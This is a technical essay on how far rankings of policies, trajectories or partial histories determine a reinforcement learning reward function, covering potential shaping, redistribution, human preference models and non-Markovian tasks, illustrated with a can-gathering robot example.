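The result also affects what kind of human feedback is useful. Whitfill and Slocum show that two people can agree on the better response to every prompt and still disagree about which of two models is better, because they weigh the prompts differently. Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. The answer measures the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so b(x) cancels.

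### From expected returns back to rewards

Suppose again that J₁ = a·J₂ + b, and let D = R₁ − a·R₂ be the difference between the rewards after rescaling R₂. Every policy then has expected return b under D.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this happens exactly when, in every state the agent can reach, all actions are equally good under D. Otherwise, a policy that reaches the state could change its expected return by switching to another action there. Let V(s) be the expected return under D from state s onwards, which is the same for every policy. Since it equals the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of what follows,

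expected D for an action in s = V(s) − γ × expected V(next state).

If we set Φ = −V, the right-hand side is γ × expected Φ(next state) − Φ(s), which is the expected amount that potential shaping adds to the action's reward. So D can differ from potential shaping only in ways that leave every action's expected reward unchanged.

This gives Skalse and Abate's theorem. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Two rewards then have the same policy ordering if and only if we can turn one into the other by combining three kinds of change:

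- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.
- *Potential shaping* may use any function Φ of states.
- *Redistribution* changes how an action's reward depends on the next state but keeps the action's expected reward the same.

Skalse and Abate prove the last part of the theorem by counting dimensions instead. The rewards that give every policy the same expected return as R form a space. The rewards that can be made from R by shaping and redistribution, with an average potential of 0 at the start, form a space inside it with the same number of dimensions, so the two spaces must be equal.

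The start state doesn't affect whether two rewards order all policies in the same way. If they agree when the robot starts at Far, they also agree when it starts at Near, and vice versa. The ordering itself may still differ between the two start states.

### Two rewards that look unrelated

The new reward in this table ranks all of the robot's policies exactly as the original one does.

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
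|---|---|---|
| Collect at Near | 6 | 2 |
| Move from Near, arrive at Far | 0 | 12 |
| Move from Near, break down | 0 | 10 |
| Collect at Far | 10 | −10 |
| Move from Far back to Near | 0 | −21 |

The new reward gives the robot 10 for breaking down and −10 for collecting the big pile. To derive it, we first double the original rewards. We then apply potential shaping with Φ = 10 at Near, 30 at Far and 0 at End, which gives 2, 17, −10, −10 and −21. Finally, we lower the reward for arriving at Far by 5 and raise the reward for breaking down by 20. This is a redistribution, since 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20.

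Every policy's new expected return is 10 less than twice its old one, so collecting at once now gets 2, going far gets 4.4, and shuttling gets −10. The return from collecting at once is still five sixths of the way from the worst policy's return to the best policy's.

But the agreement depends on the chance of a breakdown. Suppose that chance rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Under the original reward, going far is worth 4.5, so collecting at once is better. Under the new reward, going far is better, because it is worth 6.5 and collecting at once is worth only 2. The redistribution causes the disagreement, because lowering one reward by 5 and raising the other by 20 no longer cancel out in expectation. Scaling and shaping alone would have kept the two rewards in agreement. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that rewards related by potential shaping stay equivalent when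 the transition probabilities change.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that redistribution in one environment can give an action any expected reward in a second environment where its transition probabilities differ. So a reward learned from a policy ordering in a simulator isn't safe to use in the real world if the probabilities differ there. The problem disappears if rewards may depend only on the state and action, because there is then nothing to redistribute. Preferences over arbitrary lotteries of trajectories would also rule out redistribution here, since such a lottery can include a safe arrival without the risk of a breakdown.

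### A test for equivalence

Comparing the values of two reward functions directly is a poor test of whether they rank policies alike. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant changes its values greatly but leaves the ordering of policies the same. They also note that a reward function with tiny values is almost identical to its negative, even though the two order policies in opposite ways.

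It is better to put both rewards into a standard form first. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shapes the reward with the best policy's expected return from each state. For the robot's original reward, this return is 7.2 at Near and 10 at Far. After shaping, each action's expected reward shows how much the robot loses by taking that action and then behaving as well as possible.

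| Action | Original reward in standard form | New reward in standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Collect at Near | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Move from Near | 0 | 0 |
| Collect at Far | 0 | 0 |
| Move from Far | −3.52 | −7.04 |

The second column is twice the first, so the two rewards order all policies in the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that the expected returns of any fixed policy can serve as the potential, as long as we use the same policy for both rewards.

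The table also shows that the ordering determines little about the robot's reward, which is a list of five numbers. If going far is the only best policy, the ordering determines only the ratio of 1.2 to 3.52, and we can choose the unit, the two potentials and the redistribution freely.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding c to every reward raises a policy's expected return by c times its total occupancy. If runs never end, total occupancy is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so adding the constant doesn't change their order. Skalse and Abate note that adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. For example, if γ = 0.9 and c = 1, Φ is −10, and each step adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

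If runs can end, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is better, because the constant is added more times in longer runs. Suppose rewards are undiscounted, and one policy gets a total of 3 in one step while another gets a total of 2 in four steps. Adding 1 to every reward makes the totals 4 and 6, so the slower policy becomes better. Any constant above ⅓ would reverse the ranking. If both policies always took the same number of steps, adding a constant would not change the ranking.

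Skalse and colleagues define potential shaping so that Φ must be 0 in terminal states, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't count as shaping here. If Φ is −10 at Near and Far but 0 at End, shaping adds 1 to each step that continues the run and 10 to the step that ends it. The 10 makes up for the 1 per step that the robot would have received if the run had gone on forever. A designer who adds the constant without the final 10 rewards the robot for delaying the end of the run.

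Subtracting 2 from every reward changed the robot's best policy. Going far remains the best policy when the added constant is between about −1.67 and 2.27, but the rest of the ordering can still change. For example, adding 1 moves collecting at once from 83% to about 52% of the way from shuttling to going far, which changes the ranking of some randomised policies.

### Rewards that share only the best policy

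Much larger changes are possible if we only want to keep the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state if and only if the second meets the following condition. There must be a number ψ(s) for each state such that, under the second reward,

expected reward for an action in s + γ × expected ψ(next state)

equals ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal under the first reward and is less than ψ(s) for all the others. The rewards for the other actions can therefore fall without limit.

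If we keep the rewards for moving from Near and collecting at Far unchanged, ψ is 7.2 at Near and 10 at Far. The reward for collecting at Near can then be anything below 7.2, and the reward for moving back from Far anything below 10 − 0.9 × 7.2 = 3.52. If we set them to 1 and 3, going far is still best, with an expected return of 7.2. But the expected return of collecting at once falls from 6 to 1, and that of shuttling rises from 0 to about 6.1. This reverses the order of the two inferior policies, which no positive affine transformation could do.

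These limits depend on the original reward. A designer has far less freedom if the bonus must keep the same best policies for every original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that such a bonus must give every policy the same expected return. If the original reward is 0 everywhere, all policies are best, so they must all still be best with the bonus. Such a bonus therefore also preserves the whole policy ordering.

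## Why preferences over partial histories fix the reward more tightly

The Markov reward theorem leaves only the unit of the reward free, while the policy ordering in one environment also leaves potential shaping and redistribution free. These results are compatible because they start from different comparisons. The theorem assumes that the owner ranks lotteries over partial histories, including runs that stop halfway. A policy ordering covers only complete runs, and only in the mixtures that some policy can produce.

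### Shaping a run that stops partway

Because the potentials in the middle cancel, potential shaping changes the return of an n-step history by

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The first term vanishes in a complete run but remains in a history that stops partway. The table uses the earlier shaping of the can-gathering reward, with γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to 10 at Near, 20 at Far and 0 at End.

| History, starting at Near | Original return | Shaped return | Change |
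|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to Far | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Move to Far, move back | 0 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Collect at Near | 6 | −4 | −10 |
| Move to Far, collect | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| Break down on the way | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The last three histories are complete runs, so they each lose 10. The other three change by different amounts, which reverses some preferences. Under the original reward, the owner prefers the small pile to a robot that has reached Far and collected nothing. The shaped reward reverses this, because reaching Far is worth 8 and the small pile is worth −4. It also makes doing nothing better than bringing back the big pile.

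The effect fades in longer histories. A robot that is back at Near after 20 moves back and forth has lost about 8.8, and after 50 moves it has lost about 9.95. Shaping therefore affects comparisons between two long histories from the same start almost as little as it affects those between complete runs.

### The empty history

A vNM utility over partial histories, like any vNM utility, is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. But a return has a fixed zero, because the empty history contains no rewards and so has a return of 0 under every reward function.

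Suppose that R and R′ give the same ranking of all lotteries over partial histories, and that the owner is not indifferent among them all. Write G and G′ for the returns under the two rewards. By the uniqueness of utility, G′ = a·G + b for some positive a. The empty history has return 0 under both rewards, so b = 0. The return of a one-step history is the reward for that step, so R′ = a·R. The two rewards can therefore differ only by a positive scale factor, which rules out shaping.

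Adding a constant c to every reward fails for the same reason. The empty history stays at 0, but an n-step history gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. The constant can therefore reverse a preference between a short history and a long one. This is true even in a task that never ends, where the constant changes no comparison between complete runs.

This argument treats "nothing has happened yet" as the same outcome wherever the robot is, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do. But an owner might reasonably think that a robot at Far is better placed than one at Near. We could represent this by adding a value W for the state in which the history stops, so that the history's utility is its return plus γⁿW(last state). If we then shaped the reward with Φ and subtracted Φ from W, every utility would change by −Φ(first state). Comparisons between histories with the same first state would stay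 the same, so preferences between them would no longer rule out shaping.

The tighter uniqueness therefore depends on owners judging a partial history as if nothing would follow it, with no credit for a promising position. This is an odd way to judge a history that ends with a robot standing next to ten cans.

### Lotteries over complete trajectories

Between these two cases are preferences over arbitrary lotteries of complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for γ strictly between 0 and 1, such preferences determine the reward up to three kinds of change:

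- positive scaling;
- potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every possible start state;
- any change at all to the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach, such as a breakdown on the way back from Far.

The uniqueness of vNM utility implies that the returns under two such rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. After rescaling, the second reward therefore lowers the return of every complete trajectory by the same amount k. If two complete trajectories follow the same route to a reachable state s and then continue differently, the returns of both continuations must fall by the same amount, which we call Φ(s). The reward for a step from s to s′ is the return from s onwards minus γ times the return from s′ onwards, so it changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

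The condition on start states matters when the robot can start in more than one place, such as at Near or at Far. Collecting immediately gives 6 at Near and 10 at Far, but with the shaping from the table it gives −4 and −10. The shaping subtracts 10 from the run at Near and 20 from the run at Far, which reverses the owner's preference between them.

A policy ordering reveals less about the reward than preferences over partial histories do, because a policy does not control where it starts. If the robot starts at Near or Far with equal probability, this shaping lowers every policy's expected return by 15, the average of the two potentials, so the policy ordering stays the same. A policy also does not control how random transitions turn out, so redistribution leaves the policy ordering unchanged, though it can change preferences over arbitrary lotteries.

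### Comparisons without lotteries

People find sure outcomes easier to compare than lotteries, and with discounting, comparing sure outcomes can provide some of the same information about the relative sizes of rewards. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice is as good as taking the second once, and this tie determines the ratio of the two rewards.

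Usually there is no such tie. Suppose the small pile has 7 cans instead of 6. The owner prefers it to a big pile four moves away, worth 6.56, but not to one three moves away, worth 7.29. No other comparison of sure histories narrows this range, so the small pile could be worth anything between 6.56 and 7.29. Going far has an expected return of 7.2, so the robot should go far if the small pile is worth 7.1 but collect at once if it is worth 7.25. Complete and consistent answers about sure histories can therefore leave the best policy undetermined.

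| What the owner compares | What this determines | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries over partial histories | The utility of every history relative to doing nothing, up to the unit | Scaling |
| Sure partial histories | The order of the rewards and which ones are 0, and sometimes their ratios | Scaling; in some environments, any increasing change that keeps 0 at 0 |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories | Returns, up to zero and unit | Scaling; shaping with equal potential at all start states; rewards for unreachable steps |
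| Policies in one environment | Expected returns, up to zero and unit | Scaling; any shaping; redistribution |
| Best policies only | Which actions are best in each state | All of these, and how bad the inferior actions are |

*The first two rows assume that the owner compares every possible partial history. The last two assume that the agent can reach every state.*

### What people judge in a short clip

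A common way to learn a reward from people is to show them two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. Each clip is a partial history, but whether these choices fix the reward tightly depends on what people are judging.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it, or by its *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. The regret of a step is the expected return of behaving optimally from that state, minus the expected return of taking the action shown and behaving optimally afterwards.

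In one of their examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far. Most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts.

The two models also make different predictions about the can-gathering robot. A clip in which it collects the small pile has a partial return of 6 and a regret of 7.2 − 6 = 1.2. A clip in which it moves to Far has a partial return of 0 and a regret of 0, because moving was the best decision. If the robot breaks down on the way, the regret is still 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer a clip in which the robot sets out and breaks down to one in which it brings back six cans. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people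 reward good decisions over lucky outcomes, and they suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

Shaping doesn't change regret, because it changes the value of a state and the value of every action there by the same amount. So if people judge by regret, their choices can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, even though they are comparing partial histories. The regret and partial-return models agree when both clips have the same start, run to the end and involve no chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) repeats this condition. Shaping doesn't affect the comparison between such clips under either model, because they are complete runs from the same start.

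Partial return has a different weakness when all clips have the same length, as in the data Knox and colleagues used. Adding a constant to every reward then changes both partial returns equally, so we cannot infer the constant from people's choices. But the constant can change the best policy. If an agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal. Clips of different lengths would solve this, provided that people add up the rewards when they compare clips.

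Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game. The driver gains 50 for reaching the destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount on most moves. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to better driving. This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip. But the outcomes of moves in the game are never random, so the experiment cannot show whether people would forgive a good decision that turned out badly.

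Despite these results, *SP3O* (2026) describes partial return as the assumption behind most existing work, and proposes a model between partial return and regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where people judge by regret but the learning algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then treats each action's negative regret as its reward, perhaps with a constant added. Without the constant, this is the standard form from the test for equivalence, so it orders all policies correctly in the original environment, but it can fail when the environment changes. If the chance of a breakdown rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the robot should collect at once, but the learned reward is still 0 for setting out and −1.2 for collecting, so the robot sets out.

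Regret also depends on what people believe about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will approve of a move to the left. If the algorithm assumes this person knows the grid, it will infer that the left edge is valuable in itself.

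Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the value the person expects from the last state onwards. It has the same form as the utility with W above, but without discounting. The algorithm estimates the reward and the expected value separately, so a false belief can affect the expected value without distorting the reward. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range.

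The clips in this test started in different states. If they had all started in the same state, the algorithm could not have distinguished a shaped reward from a different set of expectations. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the expected values then cancelled.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

A designer who already has a reward function can use the same kinds of comparison to check it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories, or of lotteries over them, agrees with a person's. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked in opposite ways, divided by the number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

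For example, suppose a reward function gives a car 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked, but would rank the other five pairs of these four options the same way as the reward function. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

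A useful score should not depend on shaping. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two lotteries over infinite trajectories if and only if both lotteries have the same distribution of start states. If the distributions differ, some start state is more likely under the preferred lottery, and giving that state a high enough potential reverses the ranking. The coefficient is therefore guaranteed to be unaffected by shaping exactly when the two lotteries in each pair have the same start-state distribution.

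However, their experiment cut runs off after 200 steps. With their training discount factor of γ = 0.99, γ²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so about 13% of the last state's potential would remain in the return. Shaping could still change the order of two runs with similar returns.

The experiment tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a small grid world in which an agent must eat to avoid hunger but cannot eat while thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose repeatedly between two reward functions. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficients added, and with both the coefficients and a plot comparing the rankings. A choice was successful if agents trained on the chosen reward spent more time without hunger.

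| Condition | Successful choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Both kinds of help improved success and reduced workload by statistically significant amounts. With the reward functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Participants were also faster on average with help, but this difference was not statistically significant and did not include the time needed to produce the ranking.

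Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories by time without hunger, the measure they also used to judge success, instead of using a real expert's ranking. The participants' score was therefore based on what they were trying to improve, without the errors and inconsistencies of a human ranking. The results show that practitioners struggle to predict behaviour from a list of rewards and that an accurate ranking helps them a great deal, but a real expert's ranking might help less.

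## Policy and trajectory orderings that no Markov reward can express

A designer who has a ranking but no reward function can look for rewards that reproduce the ranking, but sometimes there are none. Abel and colleagues give two small examples of such rankings, along with an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward function or proves that none exists.

They imagine a designer, Alice, who decides on a task and then tries to express it as a Markov reward for a learning agent, Bob. The environment and the discount factor are fixed, and only deterministic policies count. Alice's task takes one of three forms:

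- *A set of acceptable policies.* Every acceptable policy must have a higher expected return than every other policy. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to tie for best.
- *A partial ordering of policies.* Alice ranks some pairs of policies and leaves other pairs open.
- *A partial ordering of trajectories.* Alice ranks some runs of a fixed length, for example by putting runs that reach a goal safely within thirty steps above runs that don't.

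For each form, some task in some environment has no Markov reward.

### A choice the agent never faces

The first counterexample has two states, each with two actions. One action in the start state keeps the agent there forever. Alice accepts only the policy that takes this action in the start state and action 1 in the second state. But a policy that differs only in taking action 2 in the second state behaves the same way, because neither policy ever reaches that state. Every reward function therefore gives the two policies the same expected return.

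The can-gathering robot has the same problem. Suppose its owner wants it to collect at Near, and also to be a robot that would collect at Far if it ever got there. A robot that collects at Near never gets to Far, so what it would do there doesn't affect its expected return, and no reward can express both wishes. A reward could express both if the robot sometimes started at Far.

### A different action in each state

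In the second counterexample, Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. Suppose an agent alternates forever between two rooms and presses a red or a green button on each visit. Alice accepts "red–green" (red in the first room, green in the second) and "green–red", but not "red–red" or "green–green". With γ = 0.9, the occupancy measures are as follows.

| Policy | Red, first room | Green, first room | Red, second room | Green, second room |
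|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Green–red | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Red–red | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Green–green | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The first two rows add up to the same numbers as the last two. Since expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, every Markov reward satisfies

J(red–green) + J(green–red) = J(red–red) + J(green–green).

The two acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher value than the two unacceptable ones, and if the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones tie with them. The same equation holds for the returns of the four possible two-step trajectories, so the example covers all three forms of task.

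The equation also shows how the two versions of an acceptable set differ. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except green–green. A reward of 1 for pressing red gives red–red a return of 10, red–green 5.26, green–red 4.74 and green–green 0, so all three acceptable policies have higher returns than the fourth. But no Markov reward can make them tie for best, because if three of the returns in the equation are equal, the fourth must be too.

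Abel and colleagues point out that changing the discount factor or transition probabilities would not make the original task expressible. The same problem affects any set of exactly two policies that differ in more than one state. If both policies are best, and both reach every state where they differ, then both of their actions are best in each of those states. A policy that copies one of them in one of those states and the other elsewhere is then also best. If one of the policies never reaches such a state, changing its action there does not change its return, as in the first counterexample.

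Abel and Ho later restated the result for sets of acceptable policies as if every finite environment had a set that no Markov reward can express. This is slightly too strong, because it fails when there is only one state. It holds whenever at least two states have more than one available action, since we can then pick two policies that differ in both states.

Abel and colleagues also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. If the robot always starts in the same square and never slips, the only obstacle is the squares it doesn't visit. A reward of −1 for turning on any of the four straight paths from the start would make the desired trajectories, and no others, optimal. If the robot can start anywhere, each square lies on paths in all four directions, and no Markov reward can express the task, for the same reason as in the button task.

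### Which axioms the counterexamples break

Bowling and colleagues trace the two failures to different parts of their theory. The first failure violates their assumption that an owner ranks policies by the histories they produce. The two policies produce identical histories at every horizon, so the owner has no basis for preferring one to the other. This diagnosis is correct. Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions excludes the same preference.

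They attribute the second failure to temporal γ-indifference, the condition that each step multiplies the differences between later histories by a fixed factor. Their printed argument considers only one first action. In the button example, they say that Alice prefers green to red in the second room after pressing red in the first. This preference is compatible with the axiom, because Alice might like green in the second room.

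The argument works if we also consider runs that begin with green, after which Alice prefers red. The factor for a step can't be negative, so a step can't reverse the order of the two continuations. No factors can therefore make green the better continuation after red and red the better continuation after green. Memorylessness fails for the same reason.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, suggests instead that such tasks violate the independence axiom. Whether they do depends on what the lotteries are over. A coin toss between red–green and green–red has the same occupancy measure as a coin toss between red–red and green–green. If only occupancy measures matter, the two coin tosses are the same lottery, and the task violates independence because each policy in the first is better than each policy in the second.

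As lotteries over histories, however, they differ, because the first always produces a run with both colours and the second never does. If Alice assigns a utility of 1 to two-step runs with both colours and 0 to the others, her preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. Bowling and colleagues' diagnosis seems more useful, because Alice cares about what happens in each run and because their diagnosis suggests a remedy.

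### Adding memory to the state

As with the owner who dislikes dawdling, the problem can be fixed by including the relevant part of the past in the state. If the state includes the last button pressed, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the other colour. With γ = 0.9, red–green and green–red then have a return of 9, while red–red and green–green have a return of 0. Policies in the enlarged environment can also depend on the last button pressed, but the best ones produce only the two alternating sequences that Alice wanted.

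Researchers have long used this method for rewards that depend on history. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), an agent earns a reward for bringing someone coffee only if that person asked for it earlier and hasn't been served. An *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states, can keep track of open requests. The reward is Markov once the environment's state includes the automaton's state. The paper also gives algorithms for agents that don't know the reward conditions in advance and have to learn what to remember.

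With several conditions, each can have its own automaton. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) combines the environment's states with the states of all the automata, and shows that the resulting Markov model gives the same rewards. However, the numbers of states multiply, so ten conditions that each require remembering one yes-or-no fact can make the environment up to 1,024 times as large. A learning agent may have to gather experience in all of these states.

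A *reward machine* is an automaton that also outputs rewards. Work on this approach continues in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), which considers office tasks where an agent must complete several sub-tasks in a set order.

Memory doesn't help with the first counterexample, because the two policies there have the same past as well as the same present.

### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

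For a fixed environment, Abel and colleagues reduce the search for a reward to a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, the method has four steps:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. Their expected returns are then linear expressions in the unknown rewards.
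3. Require every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy by at least ε. In the strict version, also require the acceptable policies to tie.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. If it is not, no Markov reward does.

The rewards also need limits, such as −1 and 1, because otherwise doubling them all would double ε.

Suppose that going far is the only acceptable policy for the can-gathering robot, and that each action has one reward. The fringe consists of collecting at once and shuttling. The linear program gives rewards of −1 for collecting at Near, about 0.37 for moving from Near, 1 for collecting at Far and −1 for moving back. Going far then has an expected return of about 1.09 and the other two policies each have −1, so ε is about 2.09. These rewards make going far the best policy, but they don't represent the owner's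 preference between collecting at once and shuttling.

The fringe keeps the problem small. A grid with 20 squares and four moves has about a trillion deterministic policies, but each of them has only 60 neighbours that differ in one square. (The count in the paper's proof omits the number of states, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

If the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they beat every other unacceptable policy too, because we can turn any policy into a best one by changing one state at a time without ever lowering its return. If we start from an acceptable policy, this path can't leave the acceptable set, since the first policy outside would be in the fringe and have a lower return. So some acceptable policy is best. No unacceptable policy can tie with it, because we could then change one into the other through a series of equally good policies, one of which would be in the fringe.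 A path that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore end inside the set, and the last policy before it enters is in the fringe. The starting policy is no better than that fringe policy, so it is worse than every acceptable policy.

For orderings of policies or trajectories, each comparison becomes one constraint. In all three cases the running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. That size includes Alice's description of the task, so if she ranks all trillion policies on the grid, the linear program has about a trillion constraints.

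### Rewards limited to a few values

Designers often prefer simple rewards, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Abel and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to finitely many values makes the problem *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof uses rewards of 0 and 1 that depend only on the next state. It starts from a logic puzzle that is known to be NP-hard. The puzzle has true-or-false variables, and each condition concerns three of them and requires either that at least one is true or that at least one is false.

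To turn the puzzle into a reward problem, we let the agent make a single choice that sends it at random to one of several final states. Two actions lead to states whose rewards the task forces to be 0 and 1. Each variable has two final states, "true" and "false", and an action that leads to each with probability ½. The task ranks this action strictly between the first two actions, so exactly one of its two states must have a reward of 1.

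A condition that at least one of x, y and z is true becomes an action that leads to their three "true" states with equal probability, and the task ranks this action above 0. A condition that at least one is false becomes the same kind of action, but ranked below 1. A suitable reward function therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If rewards could take any value, giving both states of every variable a reward of ½ would satisfy all the comparisons without solving the puzzle.

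### How often random tasks have a reward

In a small study, Abel and colleagues used their linear program to estimate what share of tasks a Markov reward can express. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much these policies differed.

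In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and as the policies became more different. Abel and colleagues considered the second trend the most striking, but they warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

The theory predicts the trend with differences between policies. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, and for each policy, only 8 of the other 80 differ from it in exactly one state. If every policy reaches every state, only such pairs are expressible, so a random pair has a 10% chance of being expressible.

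Abel and colleagues also report that many more sets were expressible when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie. This can be true only for sets of three or more policies, but the paper gives two as its default size. In a set of two, the path of single-state changes from the worse policy to a best one has to stay in the set, so the two policies must differ in a single state, and a reward can then also make them tie.

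A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward the program designed. The environment was a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire, and the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. Under the two acceptable policies, which were very cautious, an agent next to the fire chose a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

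With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it fell slightly short of matching one. This shows that an agent can learn from the designed reward, but not that the designed reward is better, because the score measured closeness to the same policies that Abel and colleagues had used to design it. They make the same point, noting that the two rewards describe different objectives.

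### Making a single policy optimal

The difficulty largely disappears if a task is just one desired policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. One such reward gives −1 for every action that departs from the policy and 0 for every action that follows it.

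For a robot that should go far, these rewards give an expected return of 0 for going far, −1 for collecting at once and about −2.05 for shuttling. Giving correct actions a reward of 1 instead would fail, as the bonus for reaching Far did, because shuttling would earn 2.84 and going far only 1.72.

Skalse and Abate consider this definition of a task too weak to be interesting, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. Giving every departure from that policy the same penalty doesn't distinguish harmless departures from disastrous ones.

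### One task in several environments

A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current room and action 2 moves it to the other room. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in room A and action 2 in room B.

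This policy takes the agent to room A in the first environment and room B in the second, and keeps it there. If rewards depend only on the room, A must have a higher reward than B in the first environment and a lower one in the second. The linear program can detect such conflicts because we can put the constraints from all the environments into a single program.

Abel and colleagues prove this only for rewards that depend on the state alone, and suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions. Their own example doesn't extend to such rewards, because a reward of −1 for each wrong action works in both environments. But an example for orderings of policies is easy to construct. Suppose a robot can pull a left or a right lever. One lever lets it into a kitchen, where it either tidies up or makes a mess, and the other ends the run. The owner ranks left above right for a robot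 that would tidy up, and right above left for a robot that would make a mess. The reward for tidying must then be higher than the reward for making a mess if the left lever opens the kitchen, and lower if the right lever does, so no single reward works in both environments.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit. This is true if she insists on the same actions everywhere. But an owner who wants a clean kitchen would rank the levers differently if their effects changed. The conflict arises because the task specifies actions regardless of their results. A goal defined by preferences over histories of what happens in the kitchen would avoid it.

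### Tasks about what the agent could do

Some tasks depend on the environment because they concern what is possible and not just what happens. Skalse and Abate call these tasks *modal*. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but returning must remain possible.

They represent such tasks with a reward that depends on the state, the action and all the transition probabilities of the environment. In any one environment those probabilities are fixed, so this is an ordinary Markov reward. But no single ordinary reward orders policies correctly in every environment, unless the dependence on transition probabilities makes no real difference. That claim is true almost by definition, so the interesting question is whether natural tasks have this dependence.

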